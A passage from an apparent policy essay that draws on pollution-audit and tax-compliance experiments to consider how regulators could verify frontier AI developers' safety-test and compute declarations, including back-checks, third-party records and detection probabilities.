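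Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants responded by cutting their pollution, and the worst polluters cut the most.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or back-checks mattered most. Back-checks were possible because a second team could return to the same chimney and take the same measurement. A regulator could back-check an AI developer's declared test by having a second team repeat it on the same version of the model.

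Some of the same researchers also tested more frequent inspections by Gujarat's own regulator. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, but compliance improved only slightly. The regulator was already inspecting the plants it suspected most, and the extra random visits found fewer serious violations. The researchers estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This strongly supports letting triggers guide inspections where an authority has good ones. However, Gujarat's regulator knew its factories well, and no AI regulator yet has comparable experience.

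### Recent work on tax audits

*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (2025), a review of many tax experiments by Antinyan and Asatryan, supports the main result on threats. They estimate that a simple reminder raises the share of people who comply by 2.7 percentage points, from about a quarter. Information about enforcement adds another 3.2 points, more than appeals to morality do. They find that the effects are probably short-lived and that selective publication makes them look somewhat larger than they are.

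Evidence on completed audits has become more favourable. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) uses random audits of American taxpayers to estimate how an audit changes later tax payments, and finds that deterrence in later years brings in at least three times as much as the audit itself. An extra dollar spent on auditing the richest tenth of taxpayers yields more than $12, compared with $5 for those with below-median incomes. The Minnesota taxpayers who treated an audit as a negotiation may therefore respond to an actual audit even if a letter doesn't deter them.

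### A few developers instead of thousands of taxpayers

Frontier AI developers have little in common with the small firms frightened by Uruguay's audit letters. Bergolo and colleagues left the largest firms out of their experiment, partly because a letter might never reach the people who decide about tax. A large AI developer employs lawyers who will know how many evaluations the European Commission has carried out, so it is unlikely to overestimate its risk of being evaluated by a factor of three. It looks more like the wealthy Minnesotans, who had good advice and could treat an audit as the start of a negotiation. A developer that expects to negotiate over an evaluation's findings could begin with the most generous account of its safety tests that it can defend.

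Large companies may still respond to inspectors. Large audit networks have plenty of lawyers, yet some of the clearest improvements after PCAOB inspections were among their clients. Personal disgrace may also deter executives more than a fine deters their company. No experiment has tested either idea on AI developers, and it would be hard to run one because there are only about ten frontier developers. Minnesota's researchers calculated that they needed about 1,600 recipients for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% rise in tax.

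The lack of third-party records is probably a bigger difference. When a developer declares that its model passed a safety test, usually nobody outside the company holds a matching record, so the declaration resembles the income that Danes reported themselves. Training compute is more like a salary if the developer rents its chips, because the cloud company knows how much it supplied and could report this to the authority. A developer that owns its data centres has no such supplier, though chip sales and electricity bills would provide a rougher check.

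If regulators verify only the compute figure, they should expect something like the Ecuadorian response. A developer could accept the cloud company's total and declare that more of it was used to answer users' questions and less for training. It could also become less careful about claims that nobody can check by matching. Suppose matching gives a 90% chance of exposing a false compute figure, while inspectors examine 8.3% of safety declarations and detect 5% of the false ones they examine. A false safety declaration then has a 0.4% chance of exposure, about a tenth of the 4.2% needed to deter the developer in the running example.

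Regulators could create some of the missing records. If outside evaluators sent their results to the authority and the developer at the same time, the developer could not later omit a bad one. A cloud company could also confirm that a declared test used the computing time it should have needed. Both would depend on people who do business with the developer, so an authority would also need safeguards like those in the Gujarat experiment.
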